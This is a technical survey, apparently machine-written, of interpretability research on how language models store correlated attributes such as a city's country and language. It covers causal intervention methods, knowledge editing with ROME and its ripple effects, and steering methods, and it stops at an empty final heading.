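A swap that changes a city's country tends to change its language too, and one that changes its latitude tends to change its longitude. If features overlapped at random, a swap should disturb all of a city's other attributes about equally. Researchers call attributes that change together entangled, but they use the word both for attributes linked by logic or geography and for attributes linked by how the model represents them.

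### What the word covers

Every city in France is in Europe, so a city's country implies its continent. Country and language are only correlated. People in most French cities speak French, but so do people in Geneva and Montreal. Neither relation determines how a language model stores cities. Two attributes are entangled for the purpose of swaps if the model stores them in the same part of its vector, so that no swap can change one alone.

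The table shows one way a model could store five cities, using separate numbers for country, continent and language.

| City | Country | Continent | Language | Stored numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | France | Europe | French | 1, 1, 1 |
| Geneva | Switzerland | Europe | French | 2, 1, 1 |
| Zurich | Switzerland | Europe | German | 2, 1, 2 |
| Montreal | Canada | North America | French | 3, 2, 1 |
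| Toronto | Canada | North America | English | 3, 2, 3 |

In this list, the country determines the continent and narrows the language down to one or two. A swap can still change the language alone, because each attribute is stored separately. For example, replacing the last number for Paris with the one for Toronto gives 1, 1, 3, which represents an English-speaking city in France.

A model could also store the same facts without a number for the continent and work the continent out from the country. Swapping the country would then always change the continent, whatever method the researcher used. If the model instead stored the sum and difference of two of the numbers, they would not be entangled for DAS, because a rotation can separate them.

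### The pairs that resisted separation

In 2024, Huang and colleagues tested whether changing one attribute of a city in Llama2-7B also changed the others. They trained a subspace for one attribute, swapped it between two cities and counted how often each of the six attributes took the source city's value. With plain DAS, whose training ignores the other attributes, swapping any attribute also tended to change the continent and the time zone. For example, swapping the continent's subspace changed the time zone 62% of the time. This is partly because most time zone names begin with a continent.

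The hardest pairs to separate were country with language and latitude with longitude. These pairs were difficult for all five methods trained on labels: both kinds of DAS, two similar kinds of mask over neurons, and the search for the subspace that a probe relies on. Even multi-task DAS, which penalises changes to the other attributes, could not fully separate them, though it could separate language from continent.

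Real-world correlation does not explain this pattern well. Latitude and longitude are less correlated than country and continent, but their answers come from the same set of numbers. The model may use the same directions to represent a number for both attributes, in which case they would share the format of the answer, not knowledge about the city.

Ambiguous names add some noise. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (2026) adapts RAVEL's city data and removes names that have several values for an attribute, such as Amsterdam, which is in both the Netherlands and the United States. Ambiguity affects the country attribute more than the continent attribute, because two cities with the same name can be in different countries on the same continent.

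The country became easier to isolate in later layers, probably because the attributes become more separate as the model processes the name. For unseen cities, the Iso score of multi-task DAS rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16. The score could also rise if the model had already copied the other attributes to later tokens, so that changing the city's vector no longer affected them. But plain DAS at layer 16 still changed the language of unseen cities 74.0% of the time, so the later layers were still using the language information in that vector.

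Because all of these tests looked only at the last token of the name, attributes that overlap there could still be separate elsewhere.

### What isolation costs

The penalty in multi-task DAS can make the targeted attribute harder to change. Suppose one direction in the vector carries information about both the country and the language. Including it in the country's subspace makes "Japan" more probable on country questions, which lowers the loss, but also makes "Japanese" more probable on language questions, which raises it. If training leaves the direction out, the language stays intact, but some information about the base city's country also stays in the vector.

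The table compares plain and multi-task DAS on unseen cities. All scores are percentages.

| Attribute | Value count | Cause, plain | Cause, multi-task | Iso, plain | Iso, multi-task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 6 | 86.4 | 69.2 | 67.3 | 92.1 |
| Latitude | 122 | 63.2 | 47.6 | 52.7 | 91.4 |
| Country | 158 | 83.8 | 65.6 | 30.1 | 82.7 |
| Language | 159 | 74.0 | 51.7 | 36.3 | 86.4 |
| Time zone | 267 | 74.0 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 92.9 |
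| Longitude | 317 | 56.6 | 46.0 | 50.3 | 93.1 |

On average, the penalty raised the Iso score from 51.3% to 89.8% and lowered the Cause score from 73.0% to 57.1%. The Cause score fell most for Language, by 22 points.

The penalty does not always lower the Cause score. For Nobel laureates in unseen wordings, it raised the average Iso score from 42.4% to 86.9%, while Cause went from 50.7% to 51.5%. For cities in the same test, Iso rose from 40.6% to 85.9%, but Cause fell from 75.3% to 55.4%. It is hard to predict a laureate's country of birth from their gender or field, but a city's country is a good predictor of its other attributes. The difference in Cause is what one would expect if the model stores related attributes together, although the two kinds of entity also differ in the layer where the swap was made and in how easily plain DAS changed them.

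Muratore and Mathis build the same requirement into the target of their method, PSI:

target = γ × (source's answers) + (1 − γ) × (base's answers)

Here γ is 1 if the base prompt asks about the swapped attribute and 0 if it asks about another. The "answers" are the unaltered model's probabilities, so for a question about another attribute, the target is the model's answer before the swap, even if it was wrong.

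### Giving Paris the country Japan

*SAEBench* illustrates the goal of isolation with an edit that makes the model place Paris in Japan but still answer that people there speak French. RAVEL's full test is stricter. If Tokyo is the source, the continent must also stay Europe, and the latitude, longitude and time zone must stay those of Paris, so the model would have to place the city in Japan while giving it coordinates in France.

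A city's country constrains its continent more than its language, since a city in Japan could be French-speaking but could hardly be in Europe. Whether it is an error for the continent to change when the country is swapped depends on the causal account. In the account that Mueller and colleagues use for the MIB benchmark, country, continent and language are variables that don't depend on each other. An account in which continent depends on country would predict "Asia" after a swap to Japan and count that answer as a success. If the model infers the continent from the country, the second account is right, and the benchmark marks a correct swap as a failure.

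The language has a different problem. Since hardly any training text describes a French-speaking city in Japan, the model may never have produced a vector for one. A swap that creates such a vector could succeed for the wrong reason, as an invented network with two numbers, x and y, shows. The vector is (1, 1) for Paris and (−1, −1) for Tokyo. The later layers compute both answers from these numbers:

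- The country is France if x + 2y is positive and Japan if it is negative.
- The language is French if y is positive and Japanese if it is negative.

Swapping x alone gives (−1, 1), and the country is still France because x + 2y is 1. Swapping y alone gives (1, −1), which changes the country to Japan but also changes the language, so neither number isolates the country.

DAS can swap along a mixed direction, though. With the direction (0.96, 0.28), the swapped vector is (−1.38, 0.31). The country is Japan because the sum is −0.77, and the language is French because y is positive. The swap passes both halves of RAVEL's test because it pushes x beyond the value for either city. The usual loss doesn't discourage this, since it depends only on the model's answers.

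### Vectors that no input produces

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of the problem in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. A vector is natural if some real input produces it. Swapping coordinates between natural vectors always gives another natural vector only if every combination of the coordinates' values occurs naturally. This is because any combination can be built by copying in one coordinate at a time, so if every swap gives a natural vector, every combination must be natural.

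Cities are far from meeting this condition. The 158 countries and 159 languages in RAVEL allow 25,122 combinations, and its 3,552 cities can cover at most 14% of them. For country and continent, only about one combination in six is possible. Even if a model stored these attributes in perfectly separate coordinates, most combinations would still be new inputs to its later layers.

Grant and colleagues also measured the problem for three common methods in language models, including Boundless DAS on the price task described earlier. Each method produced altered vectors that were further from the natural ones than two samples of natural vectors were from each other. The researchers stress that this does not by itself invalidate the methods.

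An unnatural vector is harmless for most purposes if the later layers respond to it as they would to a natural one. For example, if those layers use only the sign of a coordinate, −1.38 has the same effect as −1.

It can also produce a false confirmation. One of their examples is a network that decides by the sign of

output = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

On real inputs, h₁ and h₂ are always equal, so they cancel and only h₃ and h₄ affect the decision. Suppose the base is (1, 1, 1, 1), with output 1, and the source is (3, 3, −1, −1), with output −1. Swapping only h₂ gives (1, 3, 1, 1), whose output is −1, the same as the source's. A researcher would conclude that h₂ carries the decision, although changes in h₂ never affect the decision on real inputs. Grant and colleagues think exact cancellation is unlikely in practical models. A weaker form seems more plausible, and the first place to look for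 it is among attributes that nearly always change together.

A model with an altered vector may also answer correctly on the prompts a researcher tries but incorrectly in other contexts. RAVEL's Iso score detects some of these cases because it covers several attributes and many wordings, but no dataset covers every context.

To keep swapped vectors closer to natural ones, Grant and colleagues add a second loss to DAS:

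loss = ½‖h − h\*‖² − ½ cos(h, h\*)

Here h is the swapped vector and h\* is the average of natural vectors with the intended combination of values. The first term penalises distance from this average, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. On the price task, a small weight on this loss made the altered vectors more natural without lowering the interchange intervention accuracy. In an artificial classification task, training on a version of this loss alone reduced the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007 and made the learned subspaces work better on new classes. Grant and colleagues caution that a smaller divergence lowers the risk of misleading results but does not remove it.

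This remedy needs examples of the intended combination. A researcher can average over French-speaking Canadian cities but not French-speaking Japanese ones, because none exist. Even for the price task, the existing dataset had few suitable examples, so Grant and colleagues had to generate more.

Comparing swaps could show how much of RAVEL's entanglement comes from missing combinations of attributes. Moving the language of Munich into Geneva should give a German-speaking Swiss city, such as Zurich. Moving the language of Tokyo into Paris should give a Japanese-speaking French city, which does not exist. If both swaps also changed the country equally often, shared storage would be the likely cause, but if only the second did, the missing combination would be the better explanation.

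### Attributes that carry information about each other

Mutual information measures how much knowing one attribute reduces uncertainty about another:

I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A | B)

H(A) is the uncertainty about A in bits, and H(A | B) is the uncertainty that remains once B is known. If the five cities in the table above are equally common, the mutual information is 0.97 bits between country and continent, 0.57 between country and language, and 0.42 between continent and language. The first figure equals the entire uncertainty about the continent, because the country determines the continent. All three figures depend only on the list of cities, not on how a model stores the attributes.

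*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025; not the Huang of RAVEL) presents a method for dividing a model's vector into subspaces without specifying any variables in advance. The method rotates the vector and splits it into small groups of coordinates, then adjusts the rotation so that within each group every vector has a close neighbour. If two groups still have high mutual information, it merges them.

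One argument is that values which exclude each other, such as France and Japan, can share a subspace with little interference because they are never active together. Variables that vary independently, by contrast, should end up in perpendicular subspaces. A small network trained to compress 40 features into 12 dimensions behaved this way. The features formed two groups of 20, with at most one active in each group at a time. The network overlapped features within a group but kept the two groups perpendicular.

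Huang and Hahn decided against looking for separate subspaces for RAVEL's attributes because attributes such as country and continent are closely related. They expected that a model would not naturally place such attributes in separate subspaces, and that their method might merge them even if it did. Their small networks had independent groups, so results from those networks do not show what happens to correlated groups.

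Instead, they used the Nobel laureates in RAVEL to test what the prompt states and what the model recalls, which are easier to vary independently. If a prompt contains "Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature" and then repeats the sentence up to its last word, the model can finish with "Literature", copied from the prompt, or "Physics", recalled from training. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, changing one subspace of 256 dimensions affected only recall, and changing another of 64 dimensions affected only copying.

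Mutual information alone is a poor predictor of which attribute pairs in RAVEL are hard to separate. It doesn't obviously explain why latitude and longitude are so hard to separate, and multi-task DAS separated language and continent even though they are clearly related in the world.

### Sorting cities by which swaps succeed

*Bucketing the Good Apples* also sorts cities by which swaps succeed. It tests swaps between every pair of inputs and links two inputs if the swap works in both directions. It then searches for groups, called buckets, in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked.

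The swaps came from multi-task DAS, trained on the language of cities in Llama-3.1-8B at layer 14. Accuracy on held-out cities was only 14.3%, and about 10% of all pairs were linked. The cities formed two clean groups, one English-speaking and one Spanish-speaking, each with an accuracy of about 98%. A third group mixed all other languages and had very low accuracy.

The 98% is weak evidence that the subspace encodes language. Two cities in the English bucket have the same language, so the causal account predicts no change after a swap, and a swap that did nothing would score 100%. Between buckets, where the language has to change, the swaps mostly failed. *Bucketing the Good Apples* concludes that multi-task DAS achieved isolation by "collapsing the target representation". Swapping the subspace had little effect on other attributes because the subspace contained little information about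 language.

The information was still in the vector, since a classifier using sparse autoencoder features from the same layer assigned new cities to the right bucket with 90% accuracy. Multi-task DAS nevertheless failed to find a subspace that would transfer the language without changing the other attributes, even though its training sampled questions about language more heavily than questions about other attributes. This failure is consistent with the model storing language and country together, but also with the search having settled on a poor solution, especially since MIB's DAS scores for language in the same model are well above the floor.

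### Entanglement or the number of values

Country's low score could be due to its 158 values or its many close relations to other attributes. The scores for plain DAS help distinguish these explanations. Plain DAS changed the country almost as often as it changed the continent, but changing the country disturbed the other attributes far more, so the gap between the two scores is almost entirely due to poorer isolation.

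The number of values does not predict isolation well among the city attributes. Time zone, with 267 values, has the best Iso score with plain DAS, at 71.0%. Country and language, with 158 and 159 values, have the worst scores. Across the six attributes, the rank correlation between value count and this score is −0.09, although six attributes are too few for a precise estimate.

Continent scores higher than country even though swaps of nearly every other attribute change it. This too is consistent with entanglement, which can run in one direction. An attribute's score falls when its own swap changes other attributes, not when their swaps change it. Moving a city to another country usually implies a new continent, language and time zone, but moving it to another continent does not determine which country, language or time zone it should have.

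MIB's choice of attributes makes this worse for the country, because every check on a country swap involves either the continent, which the country determines, or the language, which is especially hard to separate from the country. Language also has to be isolated from the country, and its score is almost as low.

Entanglement is therefore the better explanation for the low country score, but it is partly related to the number of values. An attribute with 6 values can share at most 2.6 bits of information with any other attribute, while one with 158 values can share up to 7.3. Attributes with many values can therefore be more entangled, though some, such as time zone, do not score badly.

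One could separate the two explanations by restricting RAVEL to six countries, each on a different continent. The country would then have as few values as the continent but would still determine the continent. If the country were still hard to isolate from the language and the time zone, the number of values could not be the reason.

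## What this means for editing facts and steering outputs

A swap is an experiment that changes a model's answer in a single run. To change answers in practice, developers can edit the model by changing its weights, or steer it by changing its activations during a run. To move Paris to Japan by editing, a developer would alter some weights once, and every later user would get the answer "Japan". To do it by steering, the developer would add a vector at the token "Paris" in each run that should give that answer. Entangled attributes complicate both methods, because the vector at "Paris" carries the city's language and continent along with its country.

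### Rewriting one stored fact

Meng and colleagues (2022) introduced a popular editing method, rank-one model editing (ROME), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. ROME treats a weight matrix inside an MLP as a memory that maps keys to values. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) sets out the steps, which for Paris would be as follows.

1. Choose a layer, run the model on a prompt about Paris, and record the vector that enters the MLP's last weight matrix W at the end of the name. This vector is the key, k₀.
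2. Search by gradient descent for a vector v₀ that makes the model answer "Japan" when it replaces the matrix's output at that token. This is the new value.
3. Add a matrix Δ to W so that (W + Δ)k₀ = v₀.

The search in the second step also uses some prompts whose outputs should stay the same, according to *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024). In its simplest form, the added matrix is a column multiplied by a row, which gives it a rank of one:

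Δ = (v₀ − Wk₀) k₀ᵀ / (k₀ · k₀)

For any other input, with key k, the edit changes the matrix's output by

Δk = (v₀ − Wk₀) × (k₀ · k) / (k₀ · k₀)

An input whose key is perpendicular to k₀ gets no change. If the last fraction is 0.3 for Lyon, prompts about Lyon get 30% of the change meant for Paris.

The formula also shows why entanglement matters. The key at "Paris" depends only on that token and the ones before it, so it is identical in "Paris is in the country of" and "Paris is in the continent of". The edited matrix therefore produces the same v₀ for both prompts. To change only the country, v₀ has to combine the new country with everything else the matrix used to add about Paris. A search that rewards only the answer "Japan" is unlikely to find such a vector. Plain DAS has a similar objective, and its country swaps usually disturbed a city's other attributes.

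An edit can also affect too few prompts. Meng and colleagues point out that ROME's edits work in one direction. A model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. After the edit that places Paris in Japan, the model would probably still leave Paris out when asked to list Japan's cities.

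### Which other answers should follow

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen et al., 2023) uses the term "ripple effects" for the further changes that an edit implies. The table lists some of these for the edit that moves Paris to Japan.

| Question | Answer before | Consistent answer after |
|---|---|---|
| Which continent is Paris in? | Europe | Asia |
| What currency do people use in Paris? | Euro | Yen |
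| Which country is the City of Light in? | France | Japan |
| Which country is the Louvre in? | France | Japan |
| Which river flows through Paris? | Seine | Seine |
| What language do people in Paris speak? | French | Unclear |

If an edit makes Paris a Japanese city, the language its people should speak depends on what the edit is supposed to mean. If Japan had just acquired Paris, they would still speak French, but if Paris had always been Japanese, they probably would not.

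"Asia" would be an error under RAVEL's Iso score, but answers that follow from the edit earn credit on RippleEdits, Cohen and colleagues' benchmark. Good isolation helps researchers find out how a model stores attributes, but a developer who corrects a fact usually wants some other facts to change with it.

Recent editing methods still do poorly on many of these consequences. *SUIT* (2025) reports RippleEdits scores, as percentages, on 100 edits about well-known entities. It compares its own method with MEMIT, which extends ROME to many facts at once, and AlphaEdit, a later method.

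| What the question tests | AlphaEdit | SUIT | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact that follows by a logical rule | 21 | 26 | 19 |
| A fact about the new answer, such as its currency | 48 | 50 | 26 |
| The edited fact, reached through another entity | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The edited fact, under another name for the subject | 100 | 100 | 13 |
| Other valid answers to the same question | 100 | 100 | 7 |
| Facts about the subject that should not change | 60 | 50 | 22 |

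AlphaEdit and SUIT reliably change the fact itself, even under another name, but the edited model gets at most half of the fact's consequences right. It also gives wrong answers to 40% to 50% of the questions whose answers should have stayed the same. The zeros may not be due to the edits alone, because questions such as the one about the Louvre require two steps and may be hard for the unedited model too.

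*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) distinguishes between failing to update facts that depend on an edit and corrupting facts that don't. For example, if a footballer changes clubs, facts that depend on the club should change, but the player's nationality should not. The paper finds that even a modest edit can corrupt facts that should stay the same if they are densely clustered or close to the edited one, as one would expect from entanglement. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) had already proposed that correlations inside the model's vector space are the main source of ripple effects.

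Developers can't rely on those correlations to produce the right consequences. Changing a city's country will change its continent only if the model infers the continent from the country. Otherwise, the developer has to edit the continent separately. If the model stores country and language together, editing the country would also change the language, even if the developer doesn't want that. Adding prompts about the language to the search for v₀ can prevent this, but may make the country harder to change, as happened with multi-task DAS.

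*ChainEdit* (2025) uses stored rules to make the wanted consequences of an edit explicitly. One rule is that a person's mother is the father's spouse. When an edit makes Carol the father of Alice, the method queries the model for Carol's spouse, gets "Mary", and edits Alice's father and mother together. A similar rule could update a city's continent from its new country. But the rules have exceptions, since a father's spouse isn't always the child's mother, and a wrong rule adds a second false fact to the model.

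A simpler option is to state the new fact in the prompt and leave the weights unchanged. Cohen and colleagues found that this in-context editing did best on their benchmark. This method avoids having to separate the country from the language inside a vector, because the model can infer the consequences from the text. But every prompt that needs the new fact has to include it.

### Where a fact is and where an edit works

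ROME changes one layer, so a developer has to choose which one. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject's name until the model stops giving the right answer, then restores the original activations at one place at a time. They presumed the fact was located where restoring the activations did most to bring back the right answer.

According to *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that the layer where edits work best is largely unrelated to the one that causal tracing picks out. *KnowledgeDebugger* also reports that the traced layer depends on the wording. For the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, tracing led to layer 16 with "is in the middle of", layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" and layer 20 with "remains the most iconic structure in". These are a few examples, not a systematic survey, but with shifts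 this large, a method that edits a single layer has no clear target.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that causal tracing was a much better guide to which layers to edit in LLaDA than in Dream. Both models generate text by filling in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, the layers that causal tracing identified were also the best ones to edit, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The correlation was only 0.33 in Dream, because edits kept working in later layers where the tracing scores had already fallen. Two other methods of locating facts agreed closely with causal tracing in both models, so a fault in the tracing method is unlikely to explain the difference.

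The residual stream may explain why an edit can work away from where a fact is stored. Suppose layers 8 to 14 add "France" to the vector at "Paris", and later layers read the country from the sum. An edit at layer 5 can add "Japan" strongly enough to outweigh the "France" added later. The search for v₀ continues until the answer changes, so it can find such a vector even if layer 5 never stored the country. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence of where the model stores a variable, and a low swap score for a country does not mean it can't be edited.

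Better localization may still reduce side effects. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) reports that editing methods based on causal tracing often disturb facts that are similar but unrelated to the edited one. Its own method, which selects individual neurons, scored higher on both making the edit and preserving those other facts, though the edited model's text was slightly less fluent.

### Why one steering vector is not enough for 158 countries

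Steering a variable with two values is simple because the same direction works both ways. For hardness, that direction is the average vector for soft objects minus the average for hard ones. Adding it to a hard object's vector changes the value to soft, and subtracting it from a soft object's vector changes the value to hard.

One direction is not enough to steer between three countries. Suppose the codes for France, Japan and Peru are each a distance a from the other two. Adding any multiple of the France-to-Japan vector to the code for France moves it along the line through the France and Japan codes. The closest that line comes to Peru is 0.87a, at a point only 0.5a from both France and Japan, so no strength of the vector will produce "Peru". The vector also fails for cities outside France. Adding it to the code for Peru gives Peru + Japan − France, which is as far from Peru as from Japan.

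Researchers have tried several ways to steer variables with more than two values. In the table, h is the original vector and c is the code for a value.

| Option | New vector | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| One vector per value | h + c(Japan) − c(France) | A code for every value, and knowledge of the current one |
| Affine subspace | A point b + Lq | A centre b and a few directions L that all the values share |
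| Curve | The point at position u on a curve | Values with a natural order |

An affine subspace is a line, plane or larger flat space that need not pass through the origin. The numbers in q select a point in it.

### One vector for each country

With one vector per value, 158 codes are enough for every possible change from one country to another. In April 2026, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, tested this approach on chains such as Tokyo, Japan, Eastern Asia and Asia. They learned a linear map from the model's vector for a place to its vector for the larger place that contains it. Running the map backwards gave a direction v for each larger place. To change a city's country, they altered the vector at the last token of its name in every layer:

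new h = h + β‖h‖ (v(target) − v(original))

Here β sets the strength, and ‖h‖ is the length of the vector h. The map's training data came from places in Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and its test data came from places in Asia and Africa, so a high score required more than memorising the training countries.

On Llama-3.1-8B, the intended change succeeded 56% of the time, averaged over five kinds of hierarchy, including places. Directions from a linear classifier succeeded 35% of the time and average vectors 16%, while random directions of the same length almost never worked. The criterion was fairly easy to meet because the target only had to become more probable than the original answer. In a related test that compared all the answer choices, the target came first in 31.1% of cases.

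Sakata and colleagues measured side effects by applying each change to an entity it was not meant for, such as a change from France to Germany applied to a city in Egypt, and counting how often a previously right answer became wrong. This is the problem shown by Peru + Japan − France in the example above. The best method had a side-effect rate of 21%, which doesn't include changes to a city's other attributes. The classifier's directions had a rate of 19% but made far fewer of the intended changes. Average vectors had a rate of 6%, which is less impressive given how little they changed.

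Sakata and colleagues also examined ripple effects by changing only a place's country and then asking about its region and continent. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| New country | Country | Region | Continent |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the same region | 42% changed | 85% kept | 85% kept |
| In another region of the same continent | 32% changed | 55% changed | 85% kept |
| On another continent | 30% changed | 56% changed | 63% changed |

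The larger units mostly changed as a consistent edit would require. In the last row, the continent changed about twice as often as the country, although the steering vector came from the two countries. A likely reason is that the vectors for two distant countries differ mainly in features that each country shares with its neighbours, so steering can move a city to Africa without making it clearly Moroccan. The number of rival answers can't explain the gap, because a change counted as a success whenever the new label scored higher than the old one. These rates are averages over separate questions, so they don't show how often the whole chain changed correctly for the same city.

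Across all five kinds of hierarchy, 2,635 changes failed in Llama-3.1-8B, and in 86% of them the model's first choice stayed the same. Changes worked slightly more often for entities with more Wikipedia page views, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.22 in the four models. Rare values may therefore be harder to steer to, but popularity explains only a small part of the variation.

### MAxBench: reaching every value of a concept

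A steering method for countries should ideally be able to steer a model's output toward any country. *MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, September 2026) compared 10 methods on this ability, using six concepts (animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years), four models and five geometries. The geometries are shapes that a concept might have in the vector space: single directions, collections of directions, affine subspaces, regions and curves.

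For countries, they collected sentences that end just before the name of one of 30 countries, such as "The country that contains the Great Pyramid of Giza is". Each method fitted its shape to the model's vectors at that point. Appapogu and colleagues then drew random points s from the shape and used them to steer the model while it answered unrelated requests:

new h = (1 − α)h + αs

The strength α shrank as the answer went on, so the model could return to the request. Another language model judged the answers.

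Exclusivity asks whether points from the shape produce only the intended concept. Its measure, the concept score, runs from 0 for an answer without any country to 2 for one that mentions a country clearly and correctly. Completeness asks whether the points cover the whole concept. Its measure, the diversity score, also runs from 0 to 2 and adds two entropies, one for individual countries and one for continents. It is 0 if every answer mentions France, and it rises as the mentions spread more evenly. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these two scores and two others, for fluency and for following the original request:

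score = 4 / (1/concept + 1/fluency + 1/request + 1/diversity)

A harmonic mean stays low if any one of its parts is low. The table gives the overall scores, averaged over the six concepts. The curve method is missing because it needs ordered values.

| Method | Shape | Gemma-3-1B | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking in the prompt | – | 0.98 | 1.75 | 1.71 | 1.61 |
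| Differences between all pairs of averages | Affine subspace | 1.59 | 1.45 | 1.22 | 1.26 |
| Factor analysis | Affine subspace | 1.58 | 1.45 | 1.23 | 1.25 |
| Principal components | Affine subspace | 1.58 | 1.44 | 1.18 | 1.24 |
| Low-rank probe | Affine subspace | 1.56 | 1.38 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| Linear probe | Affine subspace | 1.54 | 1.35 | 1.17 | 1.24 |
| Mixture of regions | One region | 1.40 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 1.30 |
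| Autoencoder features | Several directions | 0.99 | 1.25 | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| One difference of averages | One direction | 1.04 | 1.14 | 1.10 | 0.74 |
| ReFT-r1, a trained direction | One direction | 0.68 | 1.02 | 0.78 | 0.60 |

Affine subspaces beat single directions in every model. Scores differ far less between the five methods of finding a subspace than between concepts and datasets, so the ranking of those methods means little. Shafran and colleagues' region-based method scores highest of the steering methods in Qwen but does badly in two other models. Appapogu and colleagues used only the region that best matched the concept, which puts the method at a disadvantage if a model spreads countries over several regions.

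Much of the subspaces' advantage comes from their centre b, the average of all the vectors for the concept. When Appapogu and colleagues moved the centre to the origin and kept the directions, scores fell in all four models. The centre puts the vector in the region where the model represents countries, and the directions then vary which country it represents. In Gemma-3-1B, random points around the centre scored 1.39 without any learned directions, not far below the subspaces. In the other three models they scored between 0.31 and 0.63, so the directions matter there too.

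In Gemma-3-1B, between 1 and 16 dimensions gave similar scores, although a simplex of 30 countries would need 29. The test is a weak check on how many dimensions are needed, because it requires a varied set of countries but never a particular one, so a method could score well without letting its user choose Peru. The concept score also doesn't detect changes to other attributes unless they make the answer less fluent or less relevant.

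Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than steering in every model but the smallest. On Llama-3.1-8B, prompting scored 1.98 for concept and 1.52 for diversity, while the steering methods scored at most 0.95 and 1.47. Steering therefore did worse mainly because it often failed to produce the concept at all, rather than because it covered too few of the values.

### Moving along a curve

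For values with an order, a curve offers a controlled path from one value to another, which prompting and subspaces do not. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (May 2026), Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues averaged Llama-3.1-8B's vectors for each answer and fitted smooth curves through the averages for weekdays, months, letters and ages. They then moved from one value to another in 50 small steps, either along the curve or in a straight line.

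Steering along the curve from Monday to Thursday passes through Tuesday and Wednesday, and the model's answers also went through those days. The straight line between them cuts across the circle. If the seven days were evenly spaced, the line's midpoint would be only 22% of the radius from the centre, where no day is much closer than the others. Steering along straight lines made the model jump between days that are not neighbours, and near the midpoint it sometimes gave unrelated words more probability than any single day.

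To measure this, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve to the model's normal output probabilities. For each step they calculated how far the steered probabilities p were from the nearest point q on that curve:

distance = −log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

The distance is zero if the two are identical. The table gives the total over the whole path, where lower is better.

| Values | Along the curve | Straight line | Ratio |
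|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 2.7 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 3.0 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 2.9 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 2.6 |

The ratio hardly depends on the number of values. Following the curve helps about as much with 7 weekdays as with 26 letters.

The straight and curved paths end at the same point, so the curve has no advantage for a developer who only wants to replace Monday with Thursday. It matters for partial changes, especially of continuous quantities. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of random numbers with a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 100, and the model's predictions for the next number came to match that distribution. Steering in a straight line halfway towards the vectors for a mean of 700 moved the predicted mean to about 500 but made the predictions much more spread out. For comparison,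 an even mixture of the two distributions would have a standard deviation of 224. Steering along the curve largely kept the original spread. A straight path can therefore change a second quantity along with the intended one, even though the model is able to vary the two separately.

MAxBench tested the curve method of Wurgaft and colleagues on days of the week. The curve was the highest-scoring method in Gemma-3-27B, at 1.93 against 1.84 for the best subspace. The two were nearly equal in Qwen-3.5-4B, and the curve scored lower in Llama-3.1-8B, at 1.71 against 1.81. The days lie on a circle, which fits in a plane, so a subspace already contains all seven. Leaving some days out of the fitting lowered the curve's score in all three models.

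Countries have no natural order, so there is no obvious way to draw a single curve through them. A surface might work for attributes that vary along two dimensions. Wurgaft and colleagues gave a model sequences of words that followed random walks on a 5-by-5 grid, then fitted a surface to the model's vectors for the 25 positions. Moving along one axis of the surface changed the column and mostly left the row unchanged. It would be interesting to try the same technique on latitude and longitude, which RAVEL's methods could not fully separate.

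### A better score in the wrong language

Steering can improve the number that researchers track by changing something they don't. In November 2026, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, examined an edit that is supposed to help models with mathematics in many languages. The idea is that information about the language interferes with reasoning in the middle layers. The edit therefore weakens a language subspace there and, in the standard version, strengthens it again near the output. With U as the subspace's directions and λ as the strength, each layer computes

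new h = h − λUUᵀh

The experiment tested 37 versions on Qwen2.5-7B with 250 school problems in 11 languages. The 11 language averages differ along at most 10 dimensions, so a subspace built from them can have at most 10. The table shows the share of answers that were correct, the share that were in the problem's language, and the share that were both.

| Edit | Correct | Right language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
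| None | 62.80% | 99.82% | 62.62% |
| Ten dimensions, λ = 0.5 | 65.75% | 80.58% | 53.82% |
| One dimension, λ = 1 | 64.47% | 99.31% | 64.22% |

The edit that produced the most correct answers raised the score by 3 points when only correctness counted, but lowered it by almost 9 when language counted too. Removing a single dimension raised this joint score by 1.6 points, or about 44 of the 2,750 answers. That was the best result of 37 attempts, so part of the gain may be luck.

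Punglia and colleagues produced a similar trade-off without editing the activations. They switched the worked examples in the prompt to Chinese but left each problem in its own language. Accuracy rose by 3.4 points, and the share of answers in the right language fell by 95 points. The accuracy gain from the edit may likewise come from pushing the model towards a language in which it does better. Zhao and colleagues, in an earlier study of this kind of edit (2025), reported small gains in both accuracy and use of the right language, but they tuned the edit's strength separately for each language.

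After Punglia and colleagues removed the subspace, a newly trained probe still identified the language more than 99.7% of the time, which shows that the subspace did not hold all the information about language. But the edit had a large effect on the output language, so a probe would have been a poor guide to its side effects.

### What to measure before relying on an edit

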